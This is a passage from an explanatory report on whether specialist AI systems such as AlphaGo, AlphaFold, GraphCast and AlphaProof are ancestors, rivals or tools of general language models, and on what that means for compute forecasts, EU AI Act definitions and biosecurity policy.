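GraphCast is instead a graph network, which represents the atmosphere as points on a mesh around the globe and repeatedly passes information between neighbouring points. Some of its developers had earlier used such networks to simulate how water and sand move. Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast was more accurate than Pangu-Weather on nearly every measure they could compare. AI weather prediction therefore didn't depend on the transformer, even though many developers of weather models borrowed it.

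Whether AlphaFold 2 depended on attention is less clear. The first AlphaFold did not use a transformer and was much less accurate. But DeepMind changed many other things between the two versions, so attention can't account for all of the improvement.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Language models later borrowed methods from research on games, though these methods did not depend on AlphaGo. To make chatbots more helpful, developers asked people to compare pairs of answers, trained a second network to predict their preferences, and then used reinforcement learning to make the chatbot favour answers that this network scored highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had demonstrated the method in 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI introduced the usual training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), in the same year, and also used it to train a system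 that played the video game Dota 2.

Reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer, resemble AlphaGo more closely. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in September 2024 but published few details of its training. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, revealed much more in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes two models, and the simpler one, R1-Zero, is more useful for tracing descent.

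R1-Zero started as an ordinary language model that DeepSeek had trained to predict text. DeepSeek then gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. A program checked each final answer against the known one, or ran the model's code on test cases, and rewarded correct results. It also rewarded responses that followed the required format, but it did not score the reasoning. DeepSeek gave the model no human solutions at this stage.

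The model attempted each question 16 times. For each attempt, the training program calculated

A = (r − mean) ÷ standard deviation

where r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 rewards. A positive A makes the steps in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative A makes them less likely. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and that each correct one earns a reward of 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for the correct attempts and −0.6 for the others. If only one attempt had been correct, its A would have been nearly 4, so rare successes have a stronger effect.

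R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in this way. Its score on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions became longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this.

Some people suspected that R1's ability really came from text written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denies copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledges that the web pages in its training data included some AI-written answers. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who considers it "fairly clear" that reinforcement learning alone can produce very high performance. Guo and colleagues repeated the training on a small mathematics model from August 2024, before any reasoning model existed to copy. The retrained model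 scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for a version with conventional training.

### Why language had to come first

AlphaZero could start with a random network, but R1-Zero could not. Even when two Go players are equally bad, one of them wins, so AlphaZero could learn from its first games. A random network will almost never solve a mathematics problem. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, A is zero for every attempt, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

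DeepSeek's model therefore needed its earlier training on 14.8 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), which included a lot of mathematics and code. That training enabled it to write plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then favour the good ones. DeepSeek first tried models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which did not improve meaningfully on AIME. Larger models improved substantially, and so did the small model from August 2024, which already specialised in mathematics.

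In *The Second Half*, Yao links AlphaGo to deep reinforcement learning and GPT-4 to scaling, meaning larger models and more data. Yao argues that reinforcement learning has only recently begun to work across a wide range of tasks, thanks to language and reasoning. On this view, models gained general ability by learning to predict text, and reinforcement learning, which had long worked in games, made much better use of that ability.

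### DeepSeek's failed attempt at AlphaGo's search

Guo and colleagues also tried to copy AlphaGo much more directly. They had the model break its answers into parts and used a tree search to explore different ways of continuing from each part. A value network guided the search by estimating how promising each unfinished solution was. They then trained both the model and the value network on the answers the search found and repeated the process, as AlphaZero does with its games.

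DeepSeek's search didn't work well enough at scale. Go offers about 250 moves per turn, but a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000, and a solution can be thousands of tokens long. DeepSeek limited how far the search could branch at each point, which sometimes left it stuck with mediocre solutions. The search also relied on a value network to judge whether a half-finished argument would succeed. This is hard to judge, and without good estimates the search could not keep improving the model. Guo and colleagues stress that their failure doesn't prove the approach impossible, and they found that search can still improve answers when it has a good value network from the start.

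The published training method for R1-Zero uses neither a value network nor a tree search, which leaves the model less to learn from. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, explains that AlphaGo's search suggests a better choice at every move. R1-Zero gets one reward for a whole solution, so a correct answer reinforces every step of the solution, including any mistakes.

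R1-Zero's training is closer to an earlier stage of AlphaGo's, in which one network played against older versions of itself and the result of each game raised or lowered the probability of every move it had made in that game. But this method, the policy gradient, dates from the early 1990s, and both systems could have drawn on that earlier work. The resemblance alone therefore doesn't show that one descends from the other.

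Reasoning models also do something like search within their own text, abandoning one approach and going back to try another. On competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens for simple ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest. If search means exploring several continuations before choosing one, R1 learned to do some of it without AlphaGo's algorithm.

### AlphaProof's two parents

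*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system that took much more from AlphaGo. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, which makes mathematics much like a game. The position is the list of facts established so far and goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, a short command meant to advance the proof, and Lean either carries it out or rejects it.

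As in AlphaZero, a network suggests moves and estimates the value of a position, and a tree search uses both. Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score better. If a proof splits into two parts that need three and five tactics, the value of that position is −5, because only the longer part counts.

AlphaProof's network is a transformer with 3 billion parameters, and it began as a language model. DeepMind first trained it to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs. After that, it learned from its own attempts.

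Mathematics also lacks the single starting position that lets a Go program generate endless practice games. DeepMind solved this with a version of Gemini, which translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into roughly 80 million formal statements. Even mistranslated problems were useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. Its search also had to change because there is no fixed list of legal tactics. The network proposes some, then generates more along the most important paths during the search.

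AlphaProof was built directly on methods from both AlphaZero and language models. It could hardly have worked without text prediction, because a network with random weights would almost never write a valid proof. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, and together with another system, AlphaGeometry 2, it reached a silver-medal score after several days of computing.

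AlphaZero has also influenced theorem provers built outside DeepMind. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover from the company Harmonic that uses a similar search, guided by a language model's value estimates. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces AlphaProof's search partly to an earlier prover, HyperTree Proof Search, and contrasts this line of work with newer systems that simply give a general-purpose language model access to Lean.

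It is less clear that AlphaProof led to the mathematical ability of general models. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written before the 2025 olympiad, explains that language models had learned mathematics mostly from problems with short final answers, as R1-Zero did. AlphaProof instead learned to write full proofs. Hassabis doesn't specify what the gold-medal version of Gemini took from AlphaGo, or which of AlphaGo's techniques Gemini uses now. He may mean reinforcement learning on outcomes, which DeepSeek's models also use. If he means tree search with a value network, Gemini took much more from AlphaGo.

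### The researchers who moved

Researchers also carry methods from one project to another. David Silver led the AlphaGo project, Thomas Hubert worked on AlphaZero, and Julian Schrittwieser worked on MuZero. All three co-wrote the AlphaProof paper. Schrittwieser's profile lists work on AlphaGo, AlphaProof and reinforcement learning for Gemini at Google DeepMind, followed by a move to Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. Ioannis Antonoglou, who also worked on AlphaGo and MuZero, co-founded ReflectionAI, according to Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*.

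These careers make direct borrowing more likely, since someone who spent years on self-play will presumably try similar ideas on language. The careers don't show which ideas worked. A company might also hire the same people because they are good at training large neural networks.

### What each family is made of

Trained parameters mostly don't pass between specialist systems and language models. GraphCast's parameters contain what it learned about the atmosphere and wouldn't be useful in a chatbot. What AlphaGo learned about Go is in Gemini only to the extent that people wrote about it. AlphaProof is a partial exception, because a version of Gemini produced its practice problems.

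This rules out the inheritance of knowledge but not of methods. Watt didn't need any parts from Newcomen's own engines to copy their design. The designs and training methods compare as follows:

| Family | Architecture | Data | Training signal | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | convolutional network, a design from image recognition | its own games | game results and the search's choice of moves | yes |
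| AlphaFold 2 | attention over sequences and pairs of positions | about 170,000 known structures, related sequences and its own confident predictions | errors in the structure; hidden amino acids | no |
| Protein language models (ESM) | transformer | protein sequences | hidden amino acids | no |
| GraphCast | graph network | reconstructed past weather | error against the weather that followed | no |
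| Pangu-Weather and Aurora | transformer | reconstructed past weather; for Aurora, also forecasts and climate simulations | error against the next state of the atmosphere | no |
| AlphaProof | transformer | code, mathematical text and formal problems | next token, human proof steps, then proofs that Lean accepts | yes |
| Early chatbots | transformer | text, then human comparisons of answers | next token, then predicted human preference | no |
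| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | transformer | text, then problems with known answers | next token, then correctness and format | no |

### The answer for each family

Language research influenced the weather models Pangu-Weather, Aurora and AIFS, but language models do not descend from weather models. GraphCast shares only common tools with those three models and with language models. ChatGPT would probably have appeared on the same date even if every AI weather model had failed.

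AlphaFold 2 borrowed attention and the training task of filling in hidden items from language research, but it isn't an ancestor of language models. Protein language models depend much more heavily on language research, because their whole design comes from it.

Game-playing systems are the most plausible specialist ancestors of today's general models, but only of part of them. They contributed nothing specific to the text prediction that made language models possible. Developers added reinforcement learning later, and some of its methods came directly from work on Atari games and simulated robots. AlphaGo's contribution is harder to isolate. It inspired DeepSeek to try tree search, but R1 succeeded without tree search.

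AlphaGo may still have mattered by changing what researchers thought was worth trying. Hassabis recalls that before DeepMind's work on Atari, people used reinforcement learning mostly on toy problems. If AlphaGo led laboratories and investors to keep funding reinforcement learning, reasoning models might have arrived later without it. This can't be tested, but OpenAI's separate work on games suggests that researchers would eventually have applied reinforcement learning to language models anyway.

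AlphaProof descends from both AlphaGo and language models. Whether general models descend from AlphaGo through AlphaProof depends on how Google DeepMind trained Gemini, and the published evidence on that is inconclusive.

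## Are general models replacing the specialists or using them as tools?

General models have taken over much of the work of specialist systems in mathematics. In protein design they use specialist models as tools, and in chess they are still far weaker than dedicated programs.

The answer matters for both readings. If a general model can do a specialist's work alone, the specialist was a passing stage, even if it was also an ancestor. If general models and specialists continue to do different work, the separate-lineage reading fits better. If a general model calls specialists as tools, they become parts of a larger system, and some of the credit for that system's achievements belongs to them.

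### Mathematics after AlphaProof

A year after AlphaProof's silver-medal score, a version of Gemini, a general model, reached the gold-medal standard. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to solve one of the six Millennium Prize Problems that, according to Quanta Magazine, were still open.

The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smoothly moving fluid could reach infinite speed under these equations. The agents proved that it can. In their solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that narrows, stretches and speeds up without limit in finite time, although its total energy stays finite.

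According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), all the agents ran on a new internal model and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents over from other problems, gave them that solution, and used the company's coding tool to pass useful ideas between groups.

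The successful proof came 88 hours after the first agents started. It took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 13 million tokens per agent. GPT-6 Astra, another general model, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all its attempted problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. About $6.5 million of that would be for Navier–Stokes.

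AlphaProof found proofs and wrote them in Lean, and general models now do both. They still use Lean, but it is an ordinary proof-checking program, not a specialist AI system. OpenAI's account doesn't describe how it trained the internal model, so OpenAI may well have used methods from specialist provers.

Credit for this work is disputed. OpenAI started working on the problem after hearing rumours that turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved a version without viscosity. OpenAI acknowledges that they solved that version first and denies seeing their unpublished work, but it cannot rule out that data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Even if an idea did reach the model this way, OpenAI does not mention using a specialist prover, so the result would still support the view that general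 models are replacing specialists.

### A chess-playing language model with an engine inside

Language models are far from replacing chess engines. In *LLMs vs Chess*, Ozsvald (2026) had four language models, including GPT 5.2 and Opus 4.5, play six games each against Stockfish at its lowest skill level, and they lost all 24. *LLM Chess* (2025) ranked more than 50 models by their games against an opponent that moves at random, and tested only the best against a chess engine.

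Language models play chess poorly partly because they lose track of the board. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, a July 2026 blog post, rates them as barely novices and attributes their illegal moves to this failure. A chess engine never has this problem, because its program stores the exact position. The tests predate the newest general models, so the gap may be smaller now.

A model from Princeton University shows what happens when a language model gets help. Queen, released in October 2026, contains a small language model and a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's design. The engine network evaluates the position, and the language model turns that evaluation into a move and a written explanation. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) gives these ratings on the Elo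 scale, where a player 400 points ahead should score about ten times as many points as the opponent:

| System | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| The engine network alone | 2987 |
| Queen, with both parts | 2697 |
| The language model alone | 514 |

Queen plays at grandmaster level, but nearly all of its strength comes from the specialist engine network. The language model alone lost all 32 of its games. Adding it also weakens the engine network, which is rated 290 points higher on its own. At that gap, Queen should score only about 16% against the network alone.

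In return, Queen gives reasons, which Choi and colleagues found missing from Go programs. The reasons could help weaker players if they match what the engine network detected, but that match is hard to check.

There is also little practical need for a language model to play chess well unaided, because an AI agent that can run software can run Stockfish.

### Claude runs a protein laboratory's software

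A binder is a protein that sticks to a particular target, as many drugs do. To design a new one, experts usually spend days or weeks running several AI models and choosing among the results. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's general models could do that work instead.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview received the names of the target proteins, a computing budget and about 16,000 words of instructions. Claude researched each target and chose where on its surface a binder should attach. It then installed and ran open-source specialist models for three steps:

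1. One kind of model proposed a backbone shape that would fit against the target.
2. Another chose a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape.
3. A third predicted the structure of the new protein and its target together, with a confidence score.

Claude improved the promising designs over further rounds and submitted its best 30 for each target. Two outside laboratories made the proteins and measured whether they stuck to their targets. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) did, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets.

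Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) puts the usual success rate at 10 to 15%, but that figure comes from other projects with different targets and budgets. A closer comparison is an open competition to design binders for RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins. In the competition, 9 of 245 entries bound to RBX1, compared with 28 of Claude's 90 designs. Claude's best binder bound more than ten times as tightly as the winning entry when a laboratory measured both together. However, Claude's reading list included the competition's report, which the entrants could not have had. For another target, a smooth bacterial protein, none of Claude's 90 designs worked.

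The general model contributed mostly by running the project. Shanehsazzadeh measured how well Claude's ranking put the working designs near the top, on a scale where a random order would score 0.35. Claude's ranking scored 0.48, while ranking by the specialist models' confidence score alone scored 0.52. The results give no sign that Claude improved on the specialists' predictions. But they don't show that it can't predict binding on its own, because it was following instructions to rank mainly by the specialists' score.

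People also contributed more than the word "autonomous" suggests. About a third of the instructions covered the science and the tools, and the rest covered tasks such as pacing the budget, supervising other agents and checking results. Shanehsazzadeh's team revised the management sections over several trial runs before the real test. With that help, Claude did most of the connecting work that people have had to do for AlphaFold.

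### AlphaFold's rivals are other specialists

Claude did not use AlphaFold 3 in these projects, because AlphaFold 3's licence did not allow it. On 3,532 designs from earlier research, AlphaFold 3 scored 0.55 for separating binders from failures. ESMFold2-Fast, a newer specialist from the ESM family, scored 0.62, and a combination of three newer models scored 0.66. So other specialists now outperform AlphaFold on this task, and the general model uses whichever ones work best.

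Specialist models are still improving quickly. The research organisation Biohub used ESMFold2 to design small binders for five targets important in cancer and immunology, and 36 to 88% of them worked, depending on the target. Those rates are higher than Claude's average, but the targets were mostly different, so the comparison doesn't show that Biohub's researchers are better designers. Biohub's results suggest that a general model will get better at protein design whenever somebody releases a better specialist.

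Adaptyv, one of the laboratories that tested Claude's designs, expects this division of labour to last, with general models planning the work, specialist models predicting and designing, and automated laboratories taking the measurements. Adaptyv has an interest in this idea because it sells laboratory tests to customers who design proteins this way, but products already follow the same pattern. According to Digit.fyi, Anthropic's Claude Science application connects to specialist models including Boltz-2 and OpenFold3, which both predict molecular structures. Anthropic also lets laboratories connect their own models.

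All this evidence comes from general models that had specialist tools available, so it doesn't show how well Claude could predict a protein's structure without them. It also covers only an early step in making a drug, and Anthropic acknowledges that small binders like these are not a standard form of medicine.

### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

In another biology project, a general model found a pattern by reading DNA directly. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic asked agents running Claude Mythos 5 to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for 21.5 hours, in 949 sessions and without human input. One agent carried out each task and a second reviewed it. The agents produced 19 reports for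 scientists to read.

The main result came from a side investigation, in which an agent examined the DNA beside an unusual enzyme and noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing, but lacks the genes that normally accompany it. Anthropic's scientists showed that the repeats produce short RNA molecules but had not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knew what the system does.

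Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presents the enzyme system as Claude's own discovery, made with "only high-level direction" from people. Some biologists object to the word "discovery". *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising coverage in MIT Technology Review, cites a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes is often easy, and that the real discovery is learning what the cluster does.

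Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team found the pattern first. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denies that it did.

If Claude had picked up the pattern from the Copenhagen team, the search would be much weaker evidence that general models can find new things in biological data. The objection about function applies whoever found the pattern first. Agents read the DNA in less than a day, but finding out what the system does still takes laboratory experiments.

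### The cost of writing out a weather forecast

The AI models that ECMWF and NOAA run every day are specialists. A rough calculation shows why a language model would be a poor replacement if it had to write its forecast as text.

GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. The forecast contains about 9.4 billion numbers (227 quantities at about 1.04 million grid points, over 40 steps). Willison's figures imply a price of $50 per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so having it write out a single forecast would cost about $470,000, even if each number took only one token.

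This is a problem with text as a format, so a general model that could output whole grids of numbers directly might avoid it. A language model could also run a specialist weather model and explain the result to a farmer, much as Queen's language model explains its chess engine's evaluation.

### Is text the dividing line?

One explanation for this pattern is that general models take over work that people can express as text or code, such as mathematical proofs, while specialists last where the data are grids of numbers or molecular structures and the answer has to come quickly, as in weather forecasting. The enzyme search fits this explanation too, because DNA can be written as text in a four-letter alphabet.

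Chess seems to be an exception, since a whole game can be written in a few lines of text. Speed partly explains this, because a language model that had to write out its thoughts on every position AlphaZero examines could never keep up. OpenAI's agents didn't have this problem with Navier–Stokes, because a proof is just as good if it takes 88 hours.

A chemistry test is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a raw file of numbers, in an undocumented format, from an instrument that measures the purity of chemical samples. Claude worked out the format, checked its reading against the instrument's totals for all 2,664 scans, and reported a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's figure of 96.33%. It took 19 minutes and used none of the specialised software that chemists normally need. This was one routine sample, but it shows that numerical data don't always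 require a specialist.

It probably matters more whether anyone knows a procedure for getting the answer. Chemists know how to calculate purity from such a file, so Claude could write the calculation as a program. But nobody can write down a rule that turns a protein's sequence into its shape, so AlphaFold had to learn one from known structures. There is good reason for a general model without similar training to call a model that has it.

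Evidence from business is less clear. Kerry and Mishra write that generative AI is rapidly taking over tasks once done by specialised systems, including facial recognition, medical imaging and fraud detection, but also that it often acts as a front end for specialist systems that do the main work. They rely partly on a survey in which the gap between the share of companies using any AI and the share using generative AI shrank from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 7 in 2024. This shows that generative AI is spreading, but companies that adopt it may still keep their specialist systems.

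General models can also build specialists. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave several general models one hour each to write a program that plays the video game StarCraft. The task consists entirely of code, so general models should do well if the text-or-code explanation is right. But the best model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs that won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest programs written by people. Longer runs might narrow the gap, since an hour is very little time and the models that practised most against strong opponents did best.

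Each of these programs is a specialist that can only play StarCraft. Drexler's economy of AI services depends on systems that can build new services in this way. If general models become good at this, they could replace many of the people who build specialist systems, while the systems themselves remain in use.

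## What changes for forecasts, laws and policy if one reading is right?

Forecasters, lawmakers and campaigners all have to decide whether AlphaGo and AlphaFold belong in the same category as ChatGPT, and they define that category differently. The choice sometimes changes a forecast or a legal duty, but in other cases it matters much less than one might expect.

### Did AlphaGo begin an era of large training runs?

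Many forecasts of AI progress rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected figures for 123 notable systems going back to 1952. They plotted the logarithm of compute against publication date, which turns steady exponential growth into a straight line, and worked out the doubling time from the slope:

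| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | all | 21.3 months | 1.5 times |
| 2010–2022 | regular-scale | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| September 2015–2022 | large-scale | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |

Sevilla and colleagues date the large-scale era from AlphaGo, because from late 2015 some companies trained models with 10 to 100 times more compute than expected from the existing trend. This seems to support the early-phase reading, but the boundary is partly a matter of judgement. They first picked out the large systems by eye, then chose a statistical cut-off that matched, and say they are not confident in the distinction.

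They think the break came from a sharp change in funding. They cite estimates that training AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million and that training GPT-3, three years later, cost about $4.6 million. So AlphaGo may have begun a pattern of spending, whether or not it contributed to later methods. The data can't show whether language model developers spent more because of AlphaGo or would have done so anyway.

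Game-playing systems also distort the later trend in training compute. Compute for language models grew very fast between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, but it started from a much lower level, so GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. A line drawn between those two systems implies a doubling time of more than four years, and one earlier analyst concluded from similar data that growth had stalled.

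Epoch AI's 2024 update, *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models*, leaves AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master out of the trend for the ten largest models at any time. It calls them "non-central examples of modern machine learning", since most of their compute was used to simulate games for training data. Compute at the frontier has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since about 2018 if the two Go programs are excluded, and 3.3 if they are included. Over five years, the first rate multiplies compute by about 1,300 and the second by about 390, so excluding the programs more than triples the forecast.

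Epoch AI still lists game-playing systems in its data, but it now states its main result for language models alone. It finds that their largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It is also uncertain how much of an outlier AlphaGo Zero was, because Epoch AI's dataset for trends after 2010 lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, around 300 times fewer than the comparison with GPT-3 implies. If the lower figure is right, AlphaGo Zero was not much of an outlier.

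It seems right to leave the Go programs out when forecasting language models, even if those models inherited methods from AlphaGo, because the cost of one system doesn't necessarily predict the cost of another that uses the same methods. A forecast of the most that any company will spend on a single AI project should include the Go programs.

### How the wording of a question decides the forecast

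Metaculus, a forecasting website, has long-running questions on when general AI will arrive. One sets four tasks: a conversation test, a test of understanding ambiguous sentences, a school mathematics exam and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A single unified system has to do all four, and the question explicitly rules out a bundle of subsystems that each specialise in one. Four separate specialist systems would therefore not qualify, even if each were superhuman at its task.

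Even with this wording, forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether a system like Queen, the chess model from Princeton, counts as "unified". The question's examples of "unified" are that the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe what it sees in the game. Queen explains its moves in words, but nearly all of its strength comes from a specialist network inside it.

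Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that defines artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that, in each mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. AlphaFold alone can't come close to meeting this definition, but a general model that calls AlphaFold might, because the definition doesn't require the system to do everything with one network.

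Respondents to the same survey also forecast AI's overall effect on society by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The question covers AI in general, so the effects of specialist systems can count.

Experts answered the two questions differently. On average, they gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040. The median expert gave the general-intelligence milestone an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a 25% chance of happening by 2039. Multiplying these gives about a 20% chance by 2039. The comparison is rough because it sets an average beside a product of medians, and because the milestone formally depends on whether most of the panel agrees that such a system exists. Still, it suggests that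 some experts expect AI to matter as much as agriculture before any system meets the strict definition. They may be thinking of general models that fall slightly short of it, so this isn't evidence that they expect much from specialist systems.

Other milestones concern a single occupation. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an "Automated Coder", which could be a system that can only write software, as long as it is so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

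A forecaster who wants to include or exclude specialist systems should therefore say so in the question. These wordings would give clear results:

| Aim | Wording | Does AlphaFold count? |
|---|---|---|
| Include specialists | "AI systems of any kind, taken together, cause a named change in a named statistic by a given date." | Yes, for its share of the change |
| Exclude specialists | "One trained model does every task on this list without calling a model built for only one of them." | No |
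| Allow specialists as tools | "One product does every task on this list and may call any other model." | Only as a component |

The inclusive wording also needs a rule for assigning credit. There is no agreed standard for calling a drug "AI-discovered", for example, so people could still dispute the answer to a question about such drugs after one is on sale. A question that names the system and the step it must have performed is safer.

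### How EU law defines a general-purpose model

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must document how they built the model, give technical information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. From August 2026, the Commission can fine providers that don't comply.

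The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. That is hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a simpler indication. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or produce images or video from text. Developers use roughly this much compute to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The threshold was still in force in July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

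The guidelines apply the test to several invented models, each trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold:

| What the model does | Passes the compute test? | Generates language, images or video? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays chess or video games | Yes | No | No |
| Models weather patterns | Yes | No | No |
| Transcribes speech | Yes | Yes | No, because its tasks are too narrow |
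| Trained on a broad range of text | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The speech example shows that breadth overrides the simple test. The exception also works in the other direction, so a model that fails the test still counts if it is unusually general. AlphaGo Zero shows why a compute threshold alone is not enough. It could only play Go, but if it used two-thirds as much compute as GPT-3, its training took about 2 × 10²³ operations, twice the threshold.

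The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they describe how the Commission intends to enforce the law. Their criteria don't include whether a system is transformative. The category could include a mediocre chatbot but would exclude a weather model that saved thousands of lives. This makes sense for the duties in question, because they are largely meant to help companies that build many different products on one model and need to know its limits.

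Another part of the AI Act regulates AI by use, and it can apply to specialist systems. It covers systems for purposes such as biometric identification, recruitment and critical infrastructure, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Mayer Brown explains that the rules for listed uses now apply from December 2027 and those for products from August 2028. A narrow system that reads medical scans could therefore face strict requirements whether or not it counts as early transformative AI.

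The law would need more revision if specialist systems had very large effects through uses that nobody had listed. Basic research is the obvious example, and the present rules fit biology worst.

### Biological models do not fit the categories

ESM3, a successor to Meta's protein language models, can generate new protein sequences. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* points out that the largest version of ESM3 took about 10²⁴ operations to train, well above the EU's threshold. But ESM3 works with protein sequences instead of human text, so it doesn't generate language in the usual sense.

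The article suggests two ways to close the gap. The EU could decide that a protein sequence is a kind of language, or it could use the exception for models that are unusually general. The first option has some technical basis, since ESM models treat amino acids much as chatbots treat words. However, the Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and a protein sequence doesn't allow them to do this in anything like the same way. The exception therefore seems the better route, but someone would have to decide whether many tasks within biology amount to a "wide range".

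The *International AI Safety Report 2026* already includes some specialist systems within its scope, which is general-purpose AI. Its table of general-purpose systems lists AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. The report counts models that predict structures for diverse classes of molecules because people can adapt them to other tasks, such as finding where a small molecule binds or designing new ring-shaped protein fragments. It concentrates on risks at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do and leaves issues such as privacy and copyright mostly to others.

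AlphaFold 3 is general-purpose in the safety report but probably not under the Commission's simple test. Both classifications are defensible, since there is good reason for a report on emerging risks to include any model that could help someone design a dangerous molecule, and much less reason for a law about documentation for software companies to do so. Neither document therefore settles whether AlphaFold is narrow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adopts the safety report's definition, so biological models fit awkwardly there too.

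Industry and policy groups increasingly treat biological models as a separate category. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, uses "AI-enabled biological tools" to mean biological foundation models, specialised analytical software and parts of automated laboratory workflows. The category depends on a tool's subject, so it can include both narrow and fairly broad models.

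Rules written for chatbots don't transfer easily to specialist biological tools. Developers test chatbots by trying to make them give dangerous advice, then checking whether the advice is accurate. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that the equivalent test for a biological tool could mean designing a new virus and measuring how harmful it is, which would be dangerous and expensive. The chatbot test is much safer because it checks for known information rather than trying to produce new knowledge about weapons.

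An alternative is to regulate DNA synthesis, the step after the software, because someone who has designed a DNA sequence usually still needs a company to make it. In February 2026, two US senators introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would require DNA-synthesis companies to screen orders and verify customers' identities. Screening is currently voluntary in the United States. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) notes that screening relies on comparing orders with known dangerous sequences, so it might miss a sequence that an AI tool has designed to work in the same way but that resembles nothing on the list.

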